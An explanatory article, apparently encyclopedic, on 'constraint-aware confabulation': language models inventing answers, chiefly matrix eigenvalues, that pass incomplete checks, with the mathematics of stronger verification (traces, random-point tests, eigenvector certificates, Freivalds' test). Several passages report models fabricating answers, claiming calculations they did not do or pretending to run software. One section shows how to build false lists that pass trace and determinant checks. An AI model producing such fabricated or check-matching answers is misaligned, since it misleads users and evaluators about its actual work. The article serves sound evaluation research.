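# Constraint-aware confabulation: fabricated answers that pass incomplete checks in language-model evaluation

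## Why a wrong answer can pass a test

When a language model, the kind of program behind chatbots, cannot work out an answer, it sometimes makes one up. The made-up answer may share some properties with the true one, such as its sum, its rough size or whether it is even, and a test that checks only those properties counts it as correct. This error is called constraint-aware confabulation. The phrase dates from May 2026, when Agarwal, Rajbhar and Tariq J. used it in *LinAlg-Bench* for fabricated answers to matrix problems. Clinicians described confabulation in patients long before language models existed, and *Certifying Algorithms* (McConnell, Mehlhorn and colleagues, 2010) traces the partial checking of a multiplication back to al-Khwarizmi's medieval book on algebra.

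In any suspected case, it is easy to confuse whether the model invented the answer or miscalculated it with whether the test was too weak to detect either kind of error. These are separate questions, because a strict test can catch a fabrication and a lax one can pass an ordinary miscalculation.

### Confabulation, slips and lies

In neuropsychology, provoked confabulation occurs when a person answers a question without knowing the answer. *A Geometric Taxonomy of Hallucinations in LLMs* (2026) adapts this into a procedure for collecting false answers from people. One participant, asked about the rules of an American retirement account, invented a flat 15% tax on withdrawals and compulsory payouts from the age of 65. The facts were wrong, but every term belonged to the vocabulary of financial regulation, so a reader who judged only by the wording would have had no reason to object.

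Psychiatrists have also called confabulation "honest lying" because the patient believes the false memory, and *Large Language Models are Null-Shot Learners* (2024) adopts the expression. Applied to software, the word has no settled meaning. In a July 2024 document on the risks of generative AI, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) uses it for false content that a system generates and confidently presents, including invented reasoning that purports to justify an answer. This definition is broad enough to include a confident arithmetic mistake. *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (2026) uses the word only for output that stays wrong whatever the random seed or other settings at the time of use. That definition identifies persistent errors but doesn't establish whether any calculation took place.

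For studying tests, the useful definition lies between these two. A confabulation is an invented answer that a model presents as if it had computed or known it. The definition implies no intent to deceive. *Confabulation* (2024) gives the absence of malicious intent as one reason to prefer the term to "hallucination", which also has the drawback of suggesting that a program has sensory experiences. Both words come from psychiatry, and many researchers still use them interchangeably.

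An arithmetic slip differs from a fabricated answer because the model carries out the procedure but gets a step wrong. Agarwal and colleagues classified errors by what went wrong at the earliest step where a response departed from the correct calculation. They labeled a wrong product as an arithmetic error, a right number with the wrong sign as a sign error, and an abandoned or fabricated computation as a "hallucination". Two responses with the same wrong final number could therefore get different labels.

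The classification depends on the working that the model writes out, which the model can also invent. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes tools that trace activity inside the company's model Claude. When a task required the square root of 0.64, the researchers found internal activity that represented the intermediate step, the square root of 64. When it required the cosine of a large number, Claude sometimes reported a calculation of which they found no internal trace. This is strong evidence that Claude invented the working, but not proof, because by Anthropic's own account the method captures only a fraction of the model's computation. In most other cases researchers have only the text, and they have to judge from how it reads whether the answer was fabricated.

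Whether a confabulation could also be a lie depends on what the speaker believes. On the traditional definition, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (2008) examines, lying means telling another person something you believe is false, intending them to believe it. *Can LLMs Lie?* (2025) applies this distinction to language models and speaks of lying only when the model has the true answer and some incentive to give another, such as an instruction to play a salesperson who must make the sale by any means. By that standard, a model that never found the answer is not lying when it makes one up. It is harder to judge the model's false claim that it ran a calculation. Whether that claim is a lie depends on whether anything in the model represents it as false, which a wrong answer alone cannot establish.

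### Necessary conditions, complete checks and certificates

We can describe the weakness of a test more exactly than the state of a model. Swartz (1997), in *The Concepts of Necessary Conditions and Sufficient Conditions*, gives the standard definitions. A condition A is necessary for B if B must be false whenever A is false, and sufficient for B if B must be true whenever A is true. Philosophers disagree about how well these definitions fit the everyday English word "if", as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Necessary and Sufficient Conditions* explains, but they suit logical inference, which is all that checking a mathematical answer requires.

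Prime numbers have no divisors except 1 and themselves. Every prime above 2 is odd, so for numbers above 2, being odd is a necessary condition of being prime. It is not sufficient, since 9 is odd and equals 3 × 3. If a question asks for a prime between 8 and 12, and the checker (the program, model or person who decides whether an answer counts as correct) looks only at whether the answer is odd and in that range, then both the correct answer, 11, and the wrong answer, 9, pass.

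This check is incomplete because it tests only necessary conditions, and some wrong answers meet them all. Only correct answers pass a complete check, because its conditions are jointly sufficient. In the example, the checker could divide the number by every whole number from 2 up to its square root and reject it if any division leaves no remainder. This check would reject 9 because 9 is divisible by 3.

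Adding more necessary conditions does not in general make a check complete. Swartz describes a philosophy textbook that listed five conditions as jointly sufficient for hearing music from a portable cassette player. Students then pointed out that the listener must also not be deaf, must be near the earphones, and must not die before the music starts. Mathematical definitions are exact and often give a complete list of conditions, but testing them all may take a lot of work.

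A checker can make a false acceptance, marking a wrong answer correct, or a false rejection, marking a correct answer wrong. If an incomplete check tests only conditions that every correct answer meets, and applies them without mistakes, all its errors are false acceptances. A single error rate doesn't show this imbalance. *Verification Mirage* (2026) makes this point about models that check their own answers to questions on medical images, where the odds of a checking error were 56 times higher when the answer being checked was wrong.

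A complete check usually compares the answer with a reference answer, a stored solution that the test's designers take to be correct. This is reliable only if someone has already solved the problem, the stored solution is in fact correct, and the comparison treats equivalent answers such as 0.5 and 1/2 as the same.

A certificate avoids that last requirement. It is extra information supplied with an answer that lets a checker confirm it with little computation. For the statement "9 is not prime", the number 3 is a certificate, and one division confirms it. McConnell and colleagues use the example of a program that decides whether one can color the points of a network red and green so that every link joins two different colors. A bare "yes" or "no" gives the user nothing to check. Attaching the coloring proves a "yes", and attaching a closed loop with an odd number of links proves a "no",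 since the colors cannot alternate around an odd loop. The user doesn't need to know how the program found either one. If the certificate fails, the user rejects the answer even though only the certificate may be wrong, so this kind of check can produce false rejections but not false acceptances.

### What a weak check does to a score

Let *a* be the share of a model's answers that are right, and *q* the share of its wrong answers that pass the check. Assume no false rejections. All the right answers pass, and so does a fraction *q* of the remaining 1 − *a*, which gives:

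reported score = *a* + (1 − *a*)*q*

share of passes that are wrong = (1 − *a*)*q* / [*a* + (1 − *a*)*q*]

With *a* = 20% and *q* = 30%, a hundred answers include 20 right ones, which all pass, and 80 wrong ones, of which 24 pass. The reported score is therefore 44%, more than double the true figure, and 24 of the 44 passes, or 55%, are wrong. A *q* near 30% is realistic for some checkers. *Checking the Checkers* (2026) cites a language model that accepted 33.6% of wrong answers on MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems.

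The excess over the true score is (1 − *a*)*q*, which grows as *a* falls. Holding *q* at 30%:

| True accuracy *a* | Reported score | Share of passes that are wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 93% | 3% |
| 50% | 65% | 23% |
| 20% | 44% | 55% |
| 5% | 33.5% | 85% |
| 0% | 30% | 100% |

On easy tasks, an incomplete check hardly affects the score, because there are few wrong answers for it to let through. On the hardest tasks, almost every answer is wrong, so the score is close to *q*, the share of wrong answers that pass, and nearly all the answers that pass are wrong. If *q* is 30%, a model whose accuracy falls from 90% to zero as problems get harder would have its score fall only from 93% to 30%, and would seem partly competent at problems it can't solve. The same arithmetic applies to any search for something rare. *HALLMARK* (2026), a study of programs that flag fabricated citations, found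 that when only 2% of citations are fabricated, only about 16% of those flagged by even the best independent checker are actually fabricated.

In practice, checkers also reject some correct answers. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, cover the general case, in which a language model is the judge. If the judge accepts a share *q* of wrong answers and rejects a share *r* of correct ones, a model with true accuracy *a* has an expected score of *a*(1 − *r*) + (1 − *a*)*q*. When *q* is 30% and *r* is 10%, the two errors cancel at a true accuracy of 75%. The reported score is too low above that point and too high below it.

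If there are no false rejections, solving the formula for *a* gives *a* = (score − *q*)/(1 − *q*), so a score of 44% with *q* = 30% corresponds to an accuracy of 20%. This requires measuring *q*, which Lee and colleagues do with a calibration set, a sample of answers that people have also graded. In their example, which uses the judge just described and a raw score of 30%, the corrected accuracy is zero, and about 200 graded answers, half of them right and half wrong, narrow the uncertainty interval to a tenth. The method corrects the overall accuracy estimate but does not identify which passing answers are wrong.

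Estimating *q*, the share of wrong answers that pass, from a calibration set also assumes that wrong answers there pass as often as those in the test. Confabulation makes this doubtful, because *q* depends on the wrong answers as well as the check. Suppose a check tests only whether a number is odd or even. Half of the wrong answers pass if they are equally likely to be odd or even, but all of them pass if the model always gets the parity right. A less accurate model can therefore score higher than a more accurate one. A model with 10% accuracy scores 55% if half of its wrong answers pass, while a model with 30% accuracy scores 44% if a fifth of its wrong answers pass.

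An incomplete check can still help filter out wrong answers, even though its pass rate is a poor measure of accuracy. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (2025) considers a system that keeps drawing answers from a model until the checker accepts one, and shows that the accuracy of the accepted answer approaches the share of passing answers that are correct. With the figures above, that share is 45%, compared with 20% for unchecked answers.

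### A small matrix and four of its numbers

A matrix, a square table of numbers in the cases that matter here, offers a clear instance of an answer that is hard to find and has properties that are easy to find. The following one is small enough to work through by hand:

A = [[2, 1, 1], [1, 2, 1], [1, 1, 2]]

Each inner bracket is a row. The trace is the sum of the entries on the diagonal from top left to bottom right, here 2 + 2 + 2 = 6. The Frobenius norm, a measure of overall size, is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. A has three 2s and six 1s, so the norm is √(12 + 6) = √18, about 4.24.

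The determinant takes more work to compute. It is the factor by which the matrix scales volumes, with a minus sign if the matrix also mirrors them. One way to compute it, cofactor expansion, multiplies each entry in the top row by the determinant of the smaller matrix left after deleting that entry's row and column, then alternately adds and subtracts the products. For A, this gives 2(4 − 1) − 1(2 − 1) + 1(1 − 2) = 4.

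An eigenvalue of A is a number λ for which A*v* = λ*v* for some nonzero list of numbers *v*. Multiplying A by (1, 1, 1) gives (4, 4, 4), so 4 is an eigenvalue. Multiplying A by (1, −1, 0) or (1, 0, −1) gives the same list back, so 1 is also an eigenvalue, and it counts twice because the two lists point in different directions. The eigenvalues of A are therefore 4, 1 and 1.

To find the eigenvalues without guessing, one subtracts λ from each diagonal entry, expands the determinant, and solves for the values of λ that make it zero. For A, the determinant is −λ³ + 6λ² − 9λ + 4, which has a root at 4 and a double root at 1. The 6 and the 4 in this polynomial are the trace and determinant of A. The eigenvalues of any square matrix add up to its trace and multiply to its determinant, and none is larger in absolute value than the Frobenius norm. Quantities that one can compute from the problem and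 that fix some property of the answer, as these do, are called invariants.

Finding a matrix's eigenvalues takes more work than computing its trace, and the difference grows quickly with the size of the matrix. The trace of a five-by-five matrix takes four additions. Agarwal and colleagues count 60 smaller determinants, each containing the unknown λ, in the cofactor expansion needed to find its eigenvalues. The next step is to find the roots of a polynomial of degree five, which has no general formula like the quadratic formula. Anyone who has done the four additions can write down five numbers with the right sum without finding the eigenvalues.

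## Checks for an eigenvalue answer, from trace to proof

The matrix A = [[2, 1, 1], [1, 2, 1], [1, 1, 2]] has the eigenvalues 4, 1 and 1. Suppose a model cannot find them and answers {3, 2, 1}. The numbers add up to 6, the trace of A, and none exceeds the Frobenius norm of A, about 4.24. A checker that tests only the sum and this bound accepts the list. Checking the product would reveal the error, because 3 × 2 × 1 = 6 and the determinant of A is 4.

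The list {3, 2, 1} also passes a seemingly stricter test, which checks whether each coefficient of the characteristic polynomial is odd or even. The list gives (λ − 3)(λ − 2)(λ − 1) = λ³ − 6λ² + 11λ − 6, while the characteristic polynomial of A is λ³ − 6λ² + 9λ − 4. Corresponding coefficients are both odd or both even. A checker can find the true parities with little computation by working modulo 2 with the entries of A. But for a list of whole numbers, the parities depend only on how many of the numbers are odd, and both {3, 2, 1} and the true list {4, 1, 1} contain two odd numbers.

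Someone who also knows the determinant can fabricate a more convincing list, {2, 2 + √2, 2 − √2}, or roughly 2, 3.41 and 0.59. These numbers add up to 6, multiply to 4 and are all below the norm. The trace of A² rules them out. The eigenvalues of A² are the squares of those of A, so the squares of a correct list must add up to that trace, which is 18, but these add up to 16. Parity also rules the list out, because its characteristic polynomial is λ³ − 6λ² + 10λ − 4, and the coefficient of λ is even, while in A's polynomial it is 9, which is odd. Neither parity nor the determinant is the stronger check in general, because each rejects a list that the other accepts.

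| Quantity | {4, 1, 1} (correct) | {3, 2, 1} | {2, 2 + √2, 2 − √2} |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum (trace of A) | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Largest value (limit 4.24) | 4 | 3 | 3.41 |
| Product (determinant) | 4 | 6 | 4 |
| Coefficient of λ | 9 | 11 | 10 |
| Sum of squares (trace of A²) | 18 | 14 | 16 |
| Sum of cubes (trace of A³) | 66 | 36 | 48 |

### How to build a false list

Such lists can be constructed systematically, because *k* independent equations on *n* values leave *n* − *k* of them free. For A, the trace and the determinant give two equations on three values, so one value, *t*, is free. The other two must add up to 6 − *t* and multiply to 4/*t*, which makes them the roots of *z*² − (6 − *t*)*z* + 4/*t* = 0. Choosing *t* = 2 produces the list with the square roots, while *t* = 1 and *t* = 4 give the correct answer. Any other *t* between about 0.54 and 4 gives a false list of three positive numbers,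 none of them above 4. Infinitely many wrong answers therefore pass all three checks: the trace, the determinant and the norm bound. For a five-by-five matrix, the trace and the determinant leave three values free.

A bound such as the one from the norm is an even weaker check, because an inequality limits the range of the eigenvalues without reducing how many can be chosen freely. Results from Agarwal and colleagues, who gave language models five-by-five eigenvalue problems, are consistent with this. Of 20 wrong lists that the models had guessed, 17 satisfied the norm bound, 9 matched the trace and 1 matched the determinant. The trace and the determinant each supply one equation, so more lists probably matched the trace because it is far easier to compute.

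For a symmetric matrix like A, whose entries mirror each other across the diagonal, using the Frobenius norm only as a bound also discards information. The squared entries of such a matrix add up to the trace of its square, so the squares of A's eigenvalues must add up to exactly 18, the square of the norm. Together with the trace and the determinant, this equation determines all three eigenvalues. Without symmetry, the norm gives only an upper bound on the sum of squares.

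Knowing that the eigenvalues are integers can also help, as they are in the five-by-five problems of Agarwal and colleagues. The only three integers with sum 6 and product 4 are 4, 1 and 1, so the trace and determinant are then enough to check an answer for A. For some other matrices, they are not enough. Both {6, 6, 1} and {9, 2, 2} have sum 13 and product 36, so a checker needs something further, such as the sum of squares (73 and 89), to tell them apart.

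### Enough traces to fix the whole list

Adding traces of higher powers eventually leaves no freedom at all. Write *p*₁ for the sum of the eigenvalues, *p*₂ for the sum of their squares and *p*₃ for the sum of their cubes. These are the traces of A, A² and A³. Write *e*₁ for the sum again, *e*₂ for the sum of the products of pairs and *e*₃ for the product of all three. Newton's identities connect the two sets of numbers:

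*e*₁ = *p*₁

2*e*₂ = *e*₁*p*₁ − *p*₂

3*e*₃ = *e*₂*p*₁ − *e*₁*p*₂ + *p*₃

The traces 6, 18 and 66 give *e*₁ = 6, *e*₂ = (36 − 18)/2 = 9 and *e*₃ = (54 − 108 + 66)/3 = 4. With alternating signs, these are the coefficients of the characteristic polynomial. A polynomial has only one list of roots, counting repeats, so any list that matches all three traces is correct. Similarly, the traces of A, A², …, Aⁿ determine the *n* eigenvalues of an *n* × *n* matrix. Without the last trace, the last coefficient is undetermined. The determinant can replace that trace because it supplies the missing coefficient.

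This complete check takes little computation for a five-by-five matrix. A checker computes A² and A³ in full, with 125 multiplications each, then uses them to compute the traces of A⁴ and A⁵, with 25 multiplications each. After these 300 multiplications, the checker computes the sums of powers of the claimed eigenvalues. The ten models that Agarwal and colleagues tested multiplied five-by-five matrices correctly in 185 of 200 attempts, so most of the individual steps are of a kind they could usually do. In this check, however, the steps depend on one another and the numbers grow.

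### Comparing two polynomials at one random point

A checker can also test the whole characteristic polynomial without writing it out. It picks a number *x* and computes both the determinant of *x*I − A, where I is the identity matrix, and the product of *x* − λ over all the claimed eigenvalues λ. If the list is correct, the two results agree at every *x*.

For a wrong list, the two expressions agree at no more than *n* − 1 values of *x*. Both are polynomials that begin with *x*ⁿ, so subtracting one from the other cancels that term and leaves a nonzero polynomial of degree at most *n* − 1, which has at most *n* − 1 zeros. With {3, 2, 1} the difference is 2*x* − 2, which is zero only at *x* = 1. With {2, 2 + √2, 2 − √2} it is *x*, which is zero only at *x* = 0. At *x* = 2, the determinant is −2 while both false lists give 0, so checking that one value rejects both.

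At *x* = 0, the test becomes the determinant check, apart from a possible minus sign on both sides. The list {2, 2 + √2, 2 − √2} got through because the determinant check uses only this point, chosen in advance, and it is the only point where the list passes.

Dumas and Kaltofen (2014), in *Essentially Optimal Interactive Certificates in Linear Algebra*, turned the idea into a protocol for customers who buy computation from a cloud service and want to check it before paying. The service first commits to a polynomial. The customer then draws a random number from the first *cn* whole numbers, where *c* is a constant the customer chooses. The service returns the determinant at that number, with a certificate, and the customer compares the determinant with the polynomial's value at the same number. A false polynomial passes one round with probability below 1/*c*, and *k* independent rounds with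 probability below 1/*c*ᵏ. Because of the certificate, the customer's work grows only slightly faster than the time needed to read the matrix.

For a list of five eigenvalues and an *x* drawn at random from the first 500 whole numbers, at most 4 of the 500 possible values let a wrong list pass, a chance of at most 0.8%. The check is still incomplete, but the checker can make the chance of a false acceptance arbitrarily small, and a correct list always passes. Testing five different points eliminates false acceptances, since the difference cannot be zero at all five. In the random version, the checker must draw *x* after the list is submitted. If the checker used the same published *x* every time, someone could build a wrong list to match it, just as one can build a list to match the determinant.

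### Eigenvectors as certificates

A checker can also confirm an eigenvalue by multiplication if the model states an eigenvector with it. An eigenvector is a nonzero list of numbers *v* that satisfies A*v* = λ*v*. The vector (1, 1, 1) confirms the value 4, but no nonzero vector satisfies the equation for 3 or 2, so the answer {3, 2, 1} fails whatever vectors the model supplies. In the five-by-five case, checking each value takes 25 multiplications to form A*v* and five more to form λ*v*.

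This check confirms that every value on the list is an eigenvalue, but not how many times each one belongs there. The incorrect list {4, 4, 1} passes if the model gives (1, 1, 1) for the first 4, (2, 2, 2) for the second and (1, −1, 0) for the 1, because all three equations hold. Adding the trace check would catch this error, since the list sums to 9, but it would miss others. For example, if a five-by-five matrix has the eigenvalues 1, 2, 2, 2 and 3, the false list {1, 1, 2, 3, 3} passes both checks because it contains only eigenvalues and its sum equals the trace.

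The reliable remedy is to require that the vectors be independent, meaning that none is a combination of the others. The checker makes them the columns of a matrix V and puts the claimed eigenvalues on the diagonal of a matrix Λ, with zeros elsewhere. It then confirms that AV = VΛ and that V has an inverse. If both hold, A equals VΛV⁻¹, which has the same characteristic polynomial as Λ, so the list is right, including repeats. No set of vectors can pass this check for {4, 4, 1}, because every eigenvector of A for the value 4 is a multiple of (1, 1, 1).

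Some correct answers have no such certificate. The matrix [[1, 1], [0, 1]] has the eigenvalue 1 twice, but all its eigenvectors are multiples of (1, 0). A checker that requires two independent eigenvectors would reject the correct list {1, 1}, so it would have to use the traces or the polynomial test instead. Symmetric matrices don't have this problem because they always have a full set of orthogonal eigenvectors.

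Charton (2022), in *What is my math transformer doing?*, used a check of this kind on small models trained to find the eigenvalues and eigenvectors of symmetric five-by-five matrices. For a matrix M, the model predicted a list of eigenvalues and a matrix H of eigenvectors. Charton computed HᵀMH, where Hᵀ is the transpose of H, and counted the prediction as correct if the result was within 5% of the diagonal matrix of predicted eigenvalues. This check guarantees the eigenvalues only if the columns of H have length 1 and are perpendicular to each other. For example, if M is the identity matrix, its eigenvalues are all 1. But if H is twice the identity, HᵀMH is four times the identity, and a list of fours passes exactly. Confirming that HᵀH is the identity would rule out such errors with one more multiplication. As Charton points out, checking these predictions takes only a few matrix multiplications.

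### Rounding error

Replacing the 5% allowance with an exact comparison would make the checker reject some correct answers. A computer stores √2 to a limited number of digits, so the sum or product of a correct list that contains it will usually differ slightly from the exact trace or determinant. Agarwal and colleagues avoided this problem by using integer matrices and exact comparison, but they acknowledge that this left numerical robustness untested.

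Allowing a tolerance weakens even a complete check. The entries of the list {4, 1.01, 0.99} sum to 6, their squares to 18.0002 and their cubes to 66.0006. A checker that allows an error of 0.001 in each trace accepts this list, although two of its entries are off by 0.01, ten times the tolerance. Repeated eigenvalues are especially prone to this problem, because moving two equal values apart by small, equal steps leaves their sum unchanged and changes the sums of squares and cubes only in proportion to the square of the step.

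For symmetric matrices, eigenvectors give a firmer guarantee. If a model claims the eigenvalue μ with a vector *v* of length 1, some true eigenvalue lies within a distance of μ equal to the length of A*v* − μ*v*, called the residual. This holds because *v* is a combination of perpendicular eigenvectors of A. The squared residual is therefore a weighted average of the squared distances between μ and the true eigenvalues, and an average cannot be smaller than its smallest member. If a model gives the slightly wrong vector (1, 1, 0.9) for the value 4, the residual after scaling is about 0.15, so A must have an eigenvalue between 3.85 and 4.15. Two claimed values can still lie near the same eigenvalue, so the checker must also test that the claimed eigenvectors are perpendicular.

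The guarantee fails without symmetry. The only eigenvalue of the matrix A = [[1, 1000], [0, 1]] is 1. Suppose a model claims the eigenvalue 2 with the vector v = (1000, 1). Then Av is (2000, 1) and 2v is (2000, 2). The residual divided by the length of v is about 0.001, so a checker with a tolerance of 0.01 would accept the claimed eigenvalue, which is wrong by 1.

### Freivalds' test for matrix products

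Several of these checks rest on a claim that one matrix is the product of two others, such as AV = VΛ or the value of A². Multiplying two *n* × *n* matrices the ordinary way takes *n*³ multiplications. In 1977 Rūsiņš Freivalds found a faster way to check a product. *Efficiently Correcting Matrix Products* (2016) credits his method with opening up a branch of the work on certifying algorithms, which are programs that output evidence for their answers.

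To test whether AB = C, the checker fills a vector *r* with random zeros and ones, computes B*r*, multiplies the result by A, and compares this with C*r*. This takes three matrix-vector products, or about 3*n*² multiplications. A correct C always passes. Chen (2026), in *Deterministic Verification and Computation of Real Matrix Products Have the Same Arithmetic Exponent*, gives a short proof that a wrong C passes one round with a probability of at most 1/2. If C is wrong, AB − C has a nonzero entry. If every other element of *r* is held fixed, switching the element that multiplies this entry from 0 to 1 changes that row of (AB − C)*r* by the value of the entry, so at most one of the two settings can give zero. The probability that a wrong C passes 20 independent rounds is therefore below one in a million.

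An older family of checks compares row and column sums, and it fails in the same way as the determinant check. *Gaussian Variant of Freivalds' Algorithm for Efficient and Reliable Matrix Product Verification* (Ji, Mascagni and Li, 2017) takes a correct product [[5, 6], [7, 6]] and swaps its columns, giving [[6, 5], [6, 7]]. The rows still add up to 11 and 13 and the columns to 12 and 12, so the wrong matrix passes. The sums give only three independent equations for four entries, which leaves one entry free. In a five-by-five product, they leave 16 of the 25 entries free. Comparing row sums is Freivalds' test with every element of *r* fixed at 1. A random *r* of 0s and 1s catches the swapped columns half the time, for instance when it is (1, 0).

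Choosing the random numbers from a larger set makes a false acceptance less likely. In arithmetic with a finite set of numbers, *Maverick* (2026) puts the chance of one in a single round at no more than one divided by the size of the set. Ji and colleagues draw the elements of *r* from the normal distribution and prove that a wrong product then passes with probability zero in exact arithmetic. On a real computer, a wrong product can still pass, but the chance shrinks as the error grows. By their formula, if one row of the product contains an error 100 times the rounding tolerance, the product passes less than 1% of the time.

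Freivalds' test is fast because it uses randomness. Chen proves that in exact real arithmetic, any method that must give the right verdict on every input needs a number of steps that grows essentially as fast as that of matrix multiplication. With the exponent of 9/4 from an OpenAI preprint, the number of steps grows as *n* to the power 2.25, compared with *n*² for one round of Freivalds' test. A method that is always right can be faster only if the checker already knows something about the error. *Efficiently Correcting Matrix Products* describes a method without randomness that finds and repairs a single wrong entry in about *n*² steps, but a fabricated matrix may be wrong everywhere.

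*Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) applies Freivalds' test to a matrix product proposed by a language model, fixing all three matrices before the review begins and drawing a new vector for each round. The test saves work only for large matrices. For five-by-five matrices, one round takes 75 multiplications and two take 150, more than the 125 needed to compute the product. Ten rounds take as many multiplications as computing the product when *n* = 30. The break-even size is larger on actual chips because, according to *Kernel Contracts* (2026), fast hardware runs large square products near its top speed and the test's thin products well below it. The test also doesn't help with a single eigenvector, since *Maverick* notes that checking one matrix-vector product this way takes as much work as computing it.

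### What a trace-only test would have reported

The models that Agarwal and colleagues tested solved 4 of the 300 five-by-five eigenvalue problems, an accuracy of 1.3%. This figure is reliable because the study compared answers with exact solutions. Applying the earlier score formula to this accuracy shows the score a weaker test might have given.

If all 296 wrong answers had matched the trace as often as the 20 guesses did, 45% of the time, a trace-only test would have accepted about 133 of them. The test would have given a score of about 46%, and 97% of the accepted answers would have been wrong. With the determinant's pass rate of 5%, the score would have been about 6%, still more than four times the true score. With the norm bound's pass rate of 85%, it would have been about 85%.

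These figures are hypothetical, and 20 cases are a weak basis for them. Even if the 20 were a random sample of the wrong answers, a standard 95% interval would run from about 26% to 66% for the trace's pass rate and from about 27% to 66% for its score. For the determinant's score, the interval would run from about 2% to 25%.

Agarwal and colleagues drew the 20 answers from those they labeled as ungrounded guesses, in which the model gave values with no supporting calculation, so the 20 are not a random sample. A much larger group of 205 answers were "complete collapses", in which the model openly abandoned the calculation and usually pretended to run software. Those answers may match the trace at a different rate than the guesses.

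Ordinary calculation errors could also raise the rate. Suppose a model expands the characteristic polynomial, gets the trace coefficient right but a later one wrong, and then solves the resulting equation correctly. The values it lists will have the right sum and pass the trace test without any fabrication. Agarwal and colleagues have published all the models' outputs, so anyone could replace the assumed 45% with a real count by adding up the values in each of the 296 wrong answers.

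## Small transformers whose errors keep the structure of the solution

More than four years before Agarwal and colleagues tested language models on eigenvalues, François Charton, then at Meta AI, found wrong answers that preserved far more of the true solution than its trace. In *Linear algebra with transformers*, Charton (2021) trained small transformers, which have the same basic design as language models, from scratch on one type of matrix problem each. Most had between 10 and 50 million parameters, and none was trained on text. Each training example paired a random matrix with the solution computed by NumPy, a standard numerical package, and all numbers had three significant digits. The models output only the answer, without intermediate steps.

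### Right eigenvalues, wrong eigenvectors

In the diagonalization task, the model receives a symmetric matrix M and must give its eigenvalues and a matrix H whose columns are the eigenvectors. In 2022 Charton ran one trained model on 50,000 random five-by-five matrices, and it passed the 5% test on HᵀMH described earlier in 92.0% of cases. Yet its eigenvalues were within 1% of the true ones in 99.9% of cases, and in 98.9% every row and column of H had a length within 0.01 of the correct value, 1.

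About 4,000 answers therefore failed, while only about 50 had eigenvalues off by more than 1%. Even if all 50 were among the failures, at least 98% of the failures contained the right eigenvalues. Weaker models showed the same pattern:

| Model | Passed | Eigenvalues within 1% | Unit lengths | Failures with right eigenvalues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5×5 | 92.0% | 99.9% | 98.9% | at least 98% |
| 5×5, half-trained | 70% | 99.6% | 96.7% | at least 98% |
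| 6×6 | 43% | 99.6% | 93.1% | at least 99% |

Most of the failed answers lacked orthogonality. The columns of a correct H are perpendicular to one another, and so are its rows. In 99.5% of the successful answers, every pair of neighboring rows or columns was within 0.03 radians (1.7°) of a right angle. In 90% of the failures, at least one pair was further off.

Charton used this to predict failure. The condition number of a matrix is the largest factor by which it stretches any vector, divided by the smallest. An orthogonal matrix changes no lengths, so its condition number is 1. For a matrix made of two unit vectors with dot product *d*, the condition number is √((1 + *d*)/(1 − *d*)), which reaches 1.045 when the vectors are about 2.5° away from perpendicular. Charton predicted success whenever the condition number of H was below 1.045. This rule was right in 99.3% of cases and correctly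 predicted 96.7% of the failures.

The rule does not use M. The identity matrix has a condition number of 1, so it would pass for every problem, although it diagonalizes only matrices that are already diagonal. The rule is therefore a badly incomplete check on answers from an unknown source. It predicts this model's failures so well because nearly all of them are of one kind.

### A close approximation that does not invert

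The inverse of a matrix M is the matrix whose product with M is the identity. Charton tested a model on 50,000 five-by-five matrices and counted an answer P as correct if PM was within 5% of the identity. 89.0% of the answers passed this test, while 98.2% were within 5% of the true inverse. So at least 84% of the answers that failed were close to the true inverse, even though their product with M was not within 5% of the identity.

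A two-by-two example shows how this can happen. The matrix M = [[1, 1], [1, 1.01]] has the inverse [[101, −100], [−100, 100]]. Suppose a model writes 102 instead of 101. The absolute values of the entries in the true inverse add up to 401, so the error is 1/401, or 0.25%. But multiplying the altered inverse by M gives [[2, 1], [0, 1]] instead of [[1, 0], [0, 1]], an error of 100% on the same measure. Using the altered inverse to solve *x* + *y* = 2 and *x* + 1.01*y* = 2.01 gives *x* = 3 and *y* = 1, but the correct solution is *x* = 1 and *y* = 1.

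The rows of M are almost the same, so the answer depends on the tiny difference between them, and inverting M magnifies any error in that difference. The condition number, which measures this sensitivity, is about 402 for M. In Charton's test, the matrices that the model inverted successfully had an average condition number of 15.8, compared with 640.5 for the failures. A rule that predicted success whenever the condition number was below 62 was right in 98.0% of cases. Since this rule uses only the input, it can flag a likely failure before the model runs.

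Some of these failures are weak evidence about the model. The inverse of [[3.01, 3], [3, 3]] is [[100, −100], [−100, 100.33…]]. With three significant digits, the last entry becomes 100, and the product with the original matrix is then [[1, 0], [−1, 0]]. A model that gave the best answer its number format allows would fail the test. In exact arithmetic, testing the product and comparing with the true inverse are both complete checks, because each accepts only the true inverse. The 5% tolerance makes them disagree, and which one to use depends on whether someone needs accurate entries or a product close to the identity.

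### Easier properties first

The order in which the models learned the properties of a solution helps explain which ones remained in their wrong answers. Charton inferred from the training curves for diagonalization that the model learned to predict the largest eigenvalue first, then the other eigenvalues, and finally the eigenvectors. A model stopped partway through training, or given a problem slightly too hard for it, would therefore get the properties it learned early right and the later ones wrong.

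The same curves show how a lenient measure can hide a lack of ability. Charton scored answers by adding up the absolute errors and dividing by the sum of the absolute true values. Squaring the errors and the true values before adding them gives more weight to the largest entries. If the true eigenvalues are 10, 5, 0, −5 and −10 and a model answers 10, 4, 1, −4 and −10, the error is 3/30, or 10%, with absolute values and 3/250, or 1.2%, with squares. At a 5% tolerance, the answer fails with absolute values and passes with squares. On ten-by-ten matrices, one model scored close to 100% with squares from the start of training, while its score with absolute values stayed very low even after 300 million examples. Charton's explanation is that the eigenvalues of such random matrices are spaced fairly evenly over a known range, so a model can predict the largest ones from the typical size of the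 entries.

Addition follows a similar order. In *Shattered Compositionality*, Zhao, Uppaal and colleagues (2026) trained small transformers to add four numbers of up to three digits. The models learned the thousands digit of the sum first and the units digit last, the reverse of the order taught in school, even when they had to write the units digit first. A half-trained model would thus tend to give a wrong sum of about the right size. Zhao and colleagues argue that models learn the easiest correlations first. The leading digit of one of the numbers gives some information about the leading digit of the sum, but each lower digit of the sum looks random until one knows the carry from it into the next digit up. The model also failed to learn the lower digits when the thousands digit in the training answers was replaced with random digits, which supports this explanation.

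### Common divisors that are not the greatest

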